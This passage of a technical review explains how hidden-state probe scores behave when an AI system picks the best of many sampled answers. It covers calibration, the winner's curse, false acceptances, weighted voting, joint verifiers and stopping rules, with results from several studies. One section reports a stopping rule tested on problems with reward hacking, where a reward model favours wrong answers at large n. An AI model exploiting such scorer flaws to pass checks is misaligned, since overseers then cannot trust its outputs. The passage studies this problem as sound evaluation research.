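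Xi and colleagues used averages of this kind to fine-tune Qwen3-14B to state its confidence as a number. On the three datasets other than TriviaQA, the expected calibration error (ECE), a measure of the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.113 when the training target for each response was its own probe score, and 0.099 when the target was the average probe score of 20 responses to the same question. The difference is small, but it fits their finding that the probe is better at identifying which questions the model can answer than which of its answers is right.

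Real probes do rank responses to the same question better than chance, so accuracy should rise with the top score, but possibly by less than the score does. Let b be the increase in the chance of being correct per unit of score among responses to the same question. In the example, b is 0. The next table varies b and keeps the same distribution of scores.

| | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
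| Average top score | 50% | 58% | 64% | 69% |
| Accuracy if b = 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy if b = 0.5 | 50% | 54% | 57% | 59% |
| Accuracy if b = 1 | 50% | 58% | 64% | 69% |

All three probes can be perfectly calibrated on single responses. Differences between questions make up 80% of the variance in scores, and differences within questions make up the other 20%. For a straight-line relation between score and accuracy, calibration at n = 1 requires only that

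0.8 × (slope between questions) + 0.2 × b = 1

With b = 0, a slope of 1.25 between questions satisfies this. The probe then scores a question with a true accuracy of 0.7 at 0.66 on average, and this underestimate offsets the meaningless differences within questions. A calibration test on single responses can't detect the problem, however many responses it includes. If b is above 1, selection makes the top score understate accuracy instead.

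Xi and colleagues' probe is weak at ranking responses to the same question but well calibrated on average. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the probe's ECE on single responses was only 0.015.

### What recalibration can and can't change

Recalibration replaces a score with a better estimate of the probability that the response is correct. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the probe's raw output by a constant T (unrelated to the sampling temperature) before applying the sigmoid. With T = 2, scores of 0.9 and 0.7 become 0.75 and 0.60. Both are lower, but the probe still selects the first response. Applying the same strictly increasing curve to all responses always preserves their ranking, so it can fully correct the stated confidence without changing probe-selected accuracy.

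Isotonic regression is a slight exception. It fits a curve that never falls but can have flat steps, so responses with different scores may end up tied. The selected response then depends on the tie-breaking rule, and accuracy can rise or fall.

A correction can change which response is chosen only if it varies between responses to the same question. Suppose two responses have uncorrected scores of 0.90 and 0.85, and the first score comes from a much noisier measurement. If the right correction multiplies their distances from 0.5 by 0.5 and 0.9 respectively, the scores become 0.70 and 0.82, and the second response wins. The system would need a way to tell which scores are noisy, such as the disagreement between several probes. Another option is to add information that the original score didn't use, such as how many other responses give the same answer.

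Better calibration does not necessarily improve answer selection, since temperature scaling can improve calibration without changing any choice. Xi and colleagues present their own probe as a well-calibrated score that selects poorly. Kim and colleagues argue that better calibration improves selection, but their verifier selects better because it also ranks better. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MATH, their joint verifier reduced ECE from 0.098 to 0.043 compared with the plain probe, and raised pooled AUROC from 0.79 to 0.95 and accuracy at n = 64 from 23.9% to 37.8%.

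Retraining the plain probe with different random seeds also suggests that probes can rank responses almost equally well but differ a great deal in how confident they are. On that same task, the standard deviation across five seeds was 0.014 for pooled AUROC but 0.104 for ECE, which is larger than the average ECE.

### Calibration of selected answers in mathematics

Kim and colleagues measured calibration both on all responses and on the selected ones, using two measures. To compute ECE, they sort responses into ten bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of responses that are correct:

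ECE = sum over bins of (share of responses in the bin) × |accuracy − average score|

The Brier score is the average of (probe score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both the Brier score and ECE. The Brier score also measures how well the probe tells correct responses from wrong ones, which ECE does not. If 70% of responses are correct, a probe that scores every response 0.7 has an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.21.

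The probe's ECE on all responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was 0.07 for MATH, 0.10 for AIME, 0.11 for AMC12 and 0.12 for Omni-MATH. Its Brier score on selected MATH responses got worse as n grew, even though accuracy improved.

| n | Accuracy of selected answers | Brier score, probe | Brier score if every answer had the same, correct confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.0% | 0.300 | 0.403 |
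| 16 | 73.5% | 0.340 | 0.390 |
| 64 | 74.3% | 0.380 | 0.382 |

The probe's values appear to be twice the ordinary Brier score, perhaps because the calculation adds the errors for "correct" and "wrong". If they were ordinary Brier scores, the probe would do worse at n = 64 than a system that assigned 100% confidence to every answer, which would score 0.257. The last column shows the score from assigning the overall accuracy, such as 74.3%, to every selected answer, doubled to match the probe's values.

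The probe's confidence is much more informative than this constant with four samples, but no better with 64. The winner's curse would produce such a decline by making the top scores too high. The scores could also become less informative because, with 64 samples, almost every problem may have some response that scores near the top of the range. We can't tell from the Brier score alone how much each effect contributes.

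A reliability diagram can help separate them. It plots accuracy against average score for each bin, so a perfectly calibrated score follows the diagonal and an overconfident one falls below it. Kim and colleagues drew these diagrams for the answers selected from 64 responses on AIME. The joint verifier was better calibrated on the answers it selected than the plain probe and the other single-response scorers were on theirs. It also had lower ECE and Brier scores on selected answers than the best of those scorers at n = 4, 16 and 64.

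The joint verifier estimates each response's chance of being correct from the hidden states of the whole set. If such estimates were exactly calibrated, the average top score would equal accuracy. Its architecture alone doesn't explain the improvement, because a version that received only one response at a time was about as well calibrated as the plain probe, or worse.

The verifier averages the raw scores of all responses with equivalent final answers before applying the sigmoid, which probably reduces the winner's curse. If 30 of 64 responses agree, the noise in their scores largely cancels, and the maximum is taken over a few distinct answers instead of 64 separate scores. Kim and colleagues introduced the averaging because equivalent answers must be equally correct, and did not test its effect on overconfidence after selection.

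### False acceptances on hard questions

Overconfidence matters most when a system uses a threshold to decide whether to answer. Suppose that the model can't answer a question and that each wrong response passes the threshold 5% of the time, independently of the others. The system then accepts a wrong answer 5% of the time with one sample, 19% with four, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, give a general formula for a reward model that accepts its top-scored response if the score is above zero. Let p be the chance that a single response is acceptable, and let a(k, n) be the chance of a false acceptance when k of the n responses are acceptable. Then

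P(false acceptance) = sum over k from 0 to n of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) × a(k, n)

For a fixed k, adding an unacceptable response can't undo a false acceptance. Either the same response still has the highest score, or the new one scores higher and is also a false acceptance. On hard questions, where p is close to zero, extra samples rarely add an acceptable response, so the risk of a false acceptance rises with n.

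The risk of false acceptance can eventually fall as more responses are sampled. Suppose p is 1%, unacceptable responses pass 5% of the time, and acceptable ones always pass and score higher than unacceptable ones. The risk grows from 5% with one sample to 51% with 64, then falls to 8% with 256 because an acceptable response has usually appeared by then. If some unacceptable responses outscore the acceptable ones, the risk may stay high.

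Rho and Lee tested this with a small language model that continued film reviews, counting a continuation as acceptable if a sentiment classifier rated it positive. As n rose from 1 to 32, false acceptances doubled from 104 to 210, while the average quality of the selected text improved. The paper describes a test set of 1,000 prompts, but the precision and false-positive rate it reports imply nearly 2,000 outputs, so the doubling is more reliable than any percentage based on these counts.

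Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence closer to mathematical reasoning in *Mining or Synthesis?*. They grouped problems by how many attempts the model needed to produce both a response that an automatic verifier accepted and one that it rejected. Human experts and two language models then checked a random sample of the accepted responses.

| Share of accepted responses judged to be false positives | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
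|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

Bayes' rule explains the direction. If a response is correct with probability α, and the verifier accepts all correct responses and wrong ones with probability ε, then a share (1 − α)ε/(α + (1 − α)ε) of the accepted responses are false positives. Needing many attempts suggests that α is low, which raises the share. If the verifier accepts exactly one response in n, the share is ε(n − 1)/(1 − ε). With ε = 2%, that is 2% at n = 2, 14% at n = 8 and 39% at n = 20.

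The human figures increase by a factor of 1.75 between the first and last groups, while the formula gives at least a fourfold increase. The data therefore support the trend but not the simple formula. One accepted response is a poor estimate of a problem's true acceptance rate, and ε probably varies between problems.

These results apply to probes only by analogy, because one experiment used a reward model as the scorer and the other used an answer verifier. Rao and colleagues are also concerned with lucky guesses that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which an answer key would count as correct. Even the stricter of the two language models found only about half as many false positives as the human experts did. An overconfident probe can therefore look well calibrated in a test on long solutions that relies on language-model judges, because the judges may accept wrong solutions.

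### Calibrating for the number of samples in use

The developer can make the reported confidence match accuracy after selection by calibrating on selected responses. For each of a set of questions not used to train the probe, the developer samples n responses and records the highest probe score and whether the response with that score is correct. A curve fitted to these pairs converts the top score into a probability that the selected response is correct. In the shared-accuracy example, a top score of 0.8 would become 0.74 at n = 4 and 0.63 at n = 64, so each n needs its own curve.

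A fixed pool of responses can supply the data for several values of n. The best-of-k formula, with k = n, weights each response by the chance that it ranks first in a random subset of n responses from the pool. Fitting the curve with these weights gives the expected result over all such subsets. With a pool of 64 and n = 16, for example, the highest-scoring response to each question has a weight of 25%, and lower-ranked responses share the rest.

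Measuring calibration on selected answers still takes many questions, even with pools, because each question provides little independent information about those answers. With 448 questions, as in most of Kim and colleagues' benchmarks, chance alone can give a perfectly calibrated probe an ECE of about 0.06 when the test uses ten bins and one selected answer per question. With AMC12's 134 questions, that ECE can reach about 0.11. Differences of a few hundredths between scorers are therefore hard to interpret. Correcting the probe's confidence with a two-parameter curve, such as a logistic regression on the raw top score, takes less data than correcting each bin separately.

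Rho and Lee adjust the acceptance threshold instead of the score. They choose the threshold τ for n samples so that

F(τ)^n = F(0)

where F(x) is the share of responses to hard prompts that score no higher than x. The chance that the best of n responses to a hard prompt exceeds τ is then the same as the chance that a single response exceeds zero. Their threshold was 0.26 at n = 4 and 0.75 at n = 32. If F(0) were 95%, a response would have to be in the top 0.16% for hard prompts to pass at n = 32, so estimating the threshold requires many responses to such prompts.

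In their experiment, the system drew 16 responses, stopped if the best one passed, and otherwise drew 16 more. This produced 63 false acceptances, compared with 210 for ordinary selection from 32 responses. The average quality score was only slightly lower, at 0.466 instead of 0.486. The rising threshold can't improve the ranking of the responses, but it makes the system stricter about accepting the best one.

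Both kinds of correction depend on the mix of questions. Suppose the probe from the shared-accuracy example moves to a benchmark where the average accuracy is 0.3 instead of 0.5. It still shrinks its signals towards 0.5, so its average score is 0.34 at n = 1 and 0.53 at n = 64. The overconfidence at n = 64 grows from 0.19 to 0.23, and a curve fitted on the old benchmark would not remove all of it. Xi and colleagues saw a related problem on single responses, where the probabilities from their TriviaQA probe did not carry over to MATH-500, although its ranking did.

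## Ways of using probe scores at larger n

Recalibrating a probe changes the confidence a system reports, but not which response it returns. To change how accuracy grows with n, the system has to use the scores differently. It can add up the scores of responses that agree, take a vote among only the highest-scored responses, score all the responses together, or stop sampling before it draws a misleading response.

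### Adding up the scores of matching answers

In score-weighted voting, the system groups the responses by final answer, adds up the scores in each group and returns the answer with the highest total. Three responses that agree and score 0.4 each (total 1.2) therefore beat a single response that scores 0.95.

One extreme score has little effect on a weighted vote. In the earlier invented question, 60% of samples gave the correct answer, 39% gave a low-scoring wrong answer and 1% gave a high-scoring wrong answer, and top-score selection fell to 8% accuracy at n = 256. If these answers score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.95, their total scores across 256 responses average about 108, 30 and 2, so the weighted vote almost always returns the correct answer.

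As n grows, a weighted vote converges on the answer with the largest product of frequency and average score, so it fails when a wrong answer is common enough. If correct responses score 0.9 and wrong ones 0.3, the correct answer wins only if the wrong one is less than three times as common. On the Volvo B58 question, Gemma answers "BMW" about 63 times as often as "Volvo". The probe ranked "Volvo" higher, but a weighted vote would return it only if its average score were more than about 63 times as high.

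Xi and colleagues tested weighted voting on TriviaQA with a version of Qwen3-14B that they had fine-tuned to state its confidence, using probe scores as training targets. The votes were therefore weighted by confidence scores that the model wrote, not by direct probe readings. The table gives results for 16 samples, with single-sample accuracy (74.69%) as the baseline.

| Method | Accuracy | Recovered share |
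|---|---|---|
| Highest stated confidence | 77.75% | 24% |
| Majority vote | 78.59% | 31% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 79.05% | 35% |
| Ceiling | 87.19% | 100% |

The weighted vote beat picking the top-scoring response by 1.3 points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.3). It beat plain voting by only 0.5 points, with an interval that includes zero, so most of the improvement over picking the top-scoring response came from counting votes. All the methods levelled off after about eight samples, so weighting didn't delay the plateau.

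Kim and colleagues tried weighted voting with direct probe scores on their five mathematics benchmarks. With 64 samples, average accuracy was 52.2%, practically the same as the 52.1% from selecting the top-scoring sample. Weighting raised accuracy by about one point each on MATH, OlympiadBench and AMC12, and lowered it by about one point each on AIME and Omni-MATH, the two hardest sets. On one Omni-MATH problem, only one of 16 solutions was correct. It had the highest probe score but lost the weighted vote because no other solution had the same answer. Weighting made a large difference only for the weak Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

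Weighted voting also depends on the size of the scores, whereas top-score selection uses only their order. A response that scores 0.9 loses to two matching responses that score 0.5 each, but it wins if the system squares the scores first (0.81 against 0.50). Higher powers bring the method closer to top-score selection, and a power of zero turns it into a majority vote. Recalibrating the probe can therefore change the answer. If a probe gives almost every response a score near 1, the weighted vote is almost the same as a majority vote.

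Weighted voting adds negligible computation, but it needs a reliable way to tell which answers match. Kim and colleagues normally used a program that compares mathematical expressions. They also tested less accurate matchers on Omni-MATH with 64 samples. A matcher based on text similarity, which agreed with the original program on 89% of pairs, lowered the weighted vote's accuracy from 32.1% to 30.1%. Random matching lowered it to 24.6%, about the accuracy of a single sample. Top-score selection needs no matching and was correct 33.4% of the time. Weighted voting is therefore a poor choice for essays, long explanations or other responses that rarely have a common final answer.

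### Voting among the top-ranked responses

Another option is to keep only the m highest-scoring responses and take a majority vote among them. With m = 1 this is top-score selection, and with m = n it is an ordinary vote. For values in between, the probe removes poor responses and the vote protects against a single response that the probe scores too highly.

Liang and colleagues tested voting among only the top-ranked responses, using CLUE, which ranks responses by the distance of their hidden states from those of past successes. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model on AIME 2024, a vote among the top 16 of 64 responses was correct on 21 of 30 problems (70.0%), compared with 17 (56.7%) for a vote of all 64. The response CLUE ranked first was correct on 20, so most of the gain came from the ranking.

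The next table averages the results over three models. The column headings give the number of responses kept out of 64.

| Benchmark | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 80.0% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 75.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 67.8% | 68.9% | 71.1% | 66.7% |
| GPQA | 51.9% | 54.2% | 55.4% | 55.5% | 54.0% |

Keeping 16 responses beat a vote of all 64 in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, and tied in the other two. It also beat CLUE's top choice in seven, but lost in two. The best number of responses to keep, m, varies even for the same model. Polaris-4B did best on AIME 2024 with at most four responses and on GPQA with 16. Anyone who picks m after seeing the test results will overestimate the gain, especially on the small AIME sets.

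These results are all for n = 64, and the best m at larger n depends on how reliable the highest scores are. In the earlier example with four score bins, 25% of responses in the top bin were correct, compared with 75% in the top two bins together. If the system always keeps 16 responses, then at n = 1,000 nearly all of them come from the top bin. If the wrong ones share an answer, the vote will almost always fail, which is worse than the 25% accuracy of top-score selection. If the system instead keeps the top fifth of responses, three quarters of the voters are correct, and accuracy approaches 100%. Keeping a fixed share is therefore safer than keeping a fixed number when the highest scores are unreliable, but it loses some of the probe's information when they are the most reliable.

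The method takes as little compute as weighted voting, but it also needs matching answers and a value for m. It can't help when a wrong answer is both popular and high-scoring. Xi and colleagues found such cases in a multiple-choice test that showed each question's options in four different orders. When Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer in all four orders, the average probe score was still 0.67.

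### Scoring all the responses together

Voting rules combine scores in a fixed way after the probe has computed them. Kim and colleagues' joint verifier, the Multi-Sequence Verifier, instead learns how to use the other responses when it scores each one. It passes the last-layer hidden states of the final-answer tokens from all n responses through one transformer layer.

In this layer, an attention operation updates the vector for each token with a weighted average of information from other tokens. The verifier does this in three ways:

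- across the answers of all responses
- within the answer of a single response
- across responses with equivalent answers.

The verifier learns how much weight to give each version. It then computes the agreement feature, the fraction of the n responses that give the same answer. A small network converts this fraction into a vector and adds it to the vector for the last answer token. A linear layer turns the sum into a raw score, as in an ordinary probe. The verifier then averages the raw scores of equivalent answers, applies the sigmoid and returns the answer with the highest result.

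Averaging can select a different answer from top-score selection and weighted voting. Suppose three responses give answer A with raw scores of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and one response gives answer B with a raw score of 1.0. Top-score selection returns A because it has the highest single score, and weighted voting returns A because it has the higher total after the sigmoid (1.77 against 0.73). But A's average raw score is 0.5, below B's 1.0, so the joint verifier returns B. An answer's popularity affects the joint verifier's result only through the agreement feature and the attention layer, and training determines how much it counts.

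The next table gives average accuracy over the five benchmarks. The single-response version has the same architecture, but receives one response at a time in training and testing.

| Scorer | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probe | 46.9% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| Single-response version | 46.7% | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| Joint verifier | 47.0% | 51.7% | 55.0% |

Joint scoring makes little difference with four samples, but its advantage over the single-response version grows to 2.1 points with 16 samples and 5.3 points with 64. Accuracy also plateaus later with joint scoring, rising by 3.3 points from 16 to 64 samples, compared with 1.6 for the plain probe and 0.1 for the single-response version. The joint results for 4, 16 and 64 samples come from three separately trained verifiers.

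Weighted voting with the single-response version's scores recovers about two of the 5.3 points without joint training, getting 51.7% of problems correct at n = 64. The joint verifier's lead over the plain probe is 2.9 points. On Omni-MATH, averaging equivalent answers added only about 0.8 points, so most of the gain there came from the trained parts. In a related test on unfinished AIME solutions, preventing attention between equivalent answers lowered pooled AUROC from 0.953 to 0.922, while removing the form of attention that covers all responses left it unchanged. Comparing responses that agree seems to matter more than comparing those that disagree.

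Scoring 16 finished solutions takes about 0.006 seconds. A language model that read the same 16 solutions and chose one took about 130 seconds and was less accurate on all five benchmarks. But the system must keep every response's answer states, and the computation needed for attention grows with the square of n. For 128 or 256 responses, Kim and colleagues divided them into groups of 64 and scored each group separately, so each response benefits only from comparisons within its own group.

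The joint verifier can also fail when the matching program is unreliable. On Omni-MATH, accuracy fell from 35.6% to 25.1% when a verifier trained with accurate matching was used with random matching. When Kim and colleagues trained the verifier with random matching and removed the averaging step, accuracy was 33.6%, almost the same as the plain probe's 33.4%, because the verifier had learned to ignore the random matches. A developer who expects poor matching should therefore train the verifier with the same matcher the system will use. The experiments cover only mathematics, so it is unknown whether joint scoring would help as much on factual questions, where probes are worse at ranking answers to the same question.

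### Stopping before wrong responses take over

If a probe's highest scores are misleading, the system can also stop sampling early. Yano and colleagues propose a rule called tail-tension stopping, which uses their estimate n* of where the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one. Since nobody knows which responses are correct while the system is running, the rule has to guess from the scores alone:

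1. Fit a mixture of two Gaussian distributions to the scores so far. Treat the group with the higher mean as correct and the other as wrong.
2. Check whether the lower group has the larger variance. If it doesn't, keep sampling.
3. If it does, calculate n* with the earlier formula, using the higher group's mean and standard deviation for correct responses and the lower group's for wrong ones.
4. Stop if the number of responses so far is at least 32 and at least n*. Otherwise draw more and repeat, up to the planned maximum.

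The system then returns the highest-scoring response it has sampled. If, for example, the means are 2 and 0 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.8, n* is about 23, so the system stops at 32. If the lower group's standard deviation is 1.5 instead, n* is about 2,981, so sampling continues.

Yano and colleagues tested the rule on reward-model scores, so the results apply to probes only by analogy. The table gives accuracy with a maximum of 8,192 responses, both for all problems and for the subset with reward hacking, where accuracy falls at large n.

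| Reward model | All, no stopping | All, with stopping | Subset, no stopping | Subset, with stopping | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Allen AI, 8 billion | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

Stopping mainly helped by saving a fifth to a third of the computation, and it never lowered overall accuracy by more than about 0.4 points at any budget. It was less successful at preventing the decline in accuracy after n = 32, avoiding only 29–44% of it on the subset.

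The rule misjudges a problem when wrong responses have the higher mean score. If they also have the larger spread, the variance check fails and the system keeps sampling while accuracy declines, just as it would without the rule. If correct responses have the larger spread, accuracy would dip and then recover at large n, but stopping prevents the recovery. Yano and colleagues found this harmful combination in 1.4% of cases, compared with 71% where the conditions favour stopping. Requiring the two means to differ by at least 1 reduces these figures to 0.4% and 57%.

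Estimation error may be a bigger problem for small samples. Suppose each group has 16 responses, both standard deviations are near 1 and the means are 1 apart. The estimated difference in spread then has a standard error of about 0.25. If the true difference is 0.2, n* is about 270,000, but an estimate one standard error too high, 0.45, would put n* at 12, and the system would stop at 32 responses. On hard questions, the first 32 responses may all be wrong, in which case both fitted groups consist of wrong responses.

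With a probe, the system would have to fit the Gaussians to raw scores. The rule would also not suit short factual answers, because their scores repeat.

Kim and colleagues tested a simpler stopping rule on hidden-state scores. Their system generates all the responses in parallel, asks for provisional answers at intervals, and stops generating once one answer's score passes a threshold. With 64 responses on MATH, a version of the joint verifier matched the best accuracy of the single-response scorers using less than half the tokens. The rule saves computation when the scores are reliable, but a single wrong answer with a high score is enough to end generation too soon.

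### Choosing n on a labelled pilot set

A developer who has questions with known answers can measure the accuracy curve instead of predicting it. They sample a pool of responses to each question, score each response with the probe and label it correct or wrong. The best-of-k formula then gives the accuracy of top-score selection at each n. Random subsets of the same pool give the curves for weighted voting and for voting among the top m, so one pilot can compare all the methods.

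Most of the compute goes to sampling. Testing values of n up to 64 on 500 questions takes 128,000 responses if each question has a pool of 256, four times the largest n. The highest point on the accuracy curve is often partly due to luck, so it makes sense to choose the smallest n that isn't clearly worse than the peak and to check its accuracy on other questions. Even where accuracy is still rising, a gain of a point or two may not justify four times as much sampling.

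Iyengar developed a planner that uses a smaller pilot, typically with 8 to 64 responses per task, to estimate how task difficulty and the scorer's errors vary. The planner then predicts the accuracy of each possible setup within a budget and picks the best. The scorers were unit tests, language-model judges and reward models, not probes. On tasks outside the pilot, the planner's choices were within 0.02 to 0.8 points of the best setup in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case.

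For software repair, the planner's best setup changed with n. It used no threshold with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter threshold with four or more. On average, its choices were 0.33 points below the best possible, compared with 2.62 for a fixed threshold of 0.5. The best way to select responses also varied between benchmarks. Choosing the response with the highest combined score from many verifiers gave a correct answer on 86–93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, the same method was correct about 43% of the time, below the 46–49% for a single judge call.

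The planner can choose well even when its predictions are inaccurate, because an error that affects all setups equally doesn't change their order. On CodeContests, its largest prediction errors averaged 3.2 to 8.5 points across budgets, but its choices were only 0.2 to 1.2 points below the best. However, its forecasts of top-score selection beyond the pilot were worse than those of a simple power law, so for a probe, including the intended n in the pilot is safer than extrapolating.

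A pilot becomes unreliable when the questions or the model change. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more of the wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct than from the 8B version. The difference disappeared when Iyengar adjusted the threshold separately for each model.

Using a single n for all questions also wastes samples on questions that already have an acceptable response. On CodeContests, Iyengar simulated a policy that stopped working on a problem once a program passed its public tests and used the remaining budget on other unsolved problems. Combined with updating the choice of model after each failure, this raised accuracy by 0.56 points for the same total budget. Wrong programs rarely passed the public tests. A probe that accepts wrong answers more often would make the policy stop at them more often, so the pilot should measure the probe's precision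 at the stopping threshold before a system uses such a policy.
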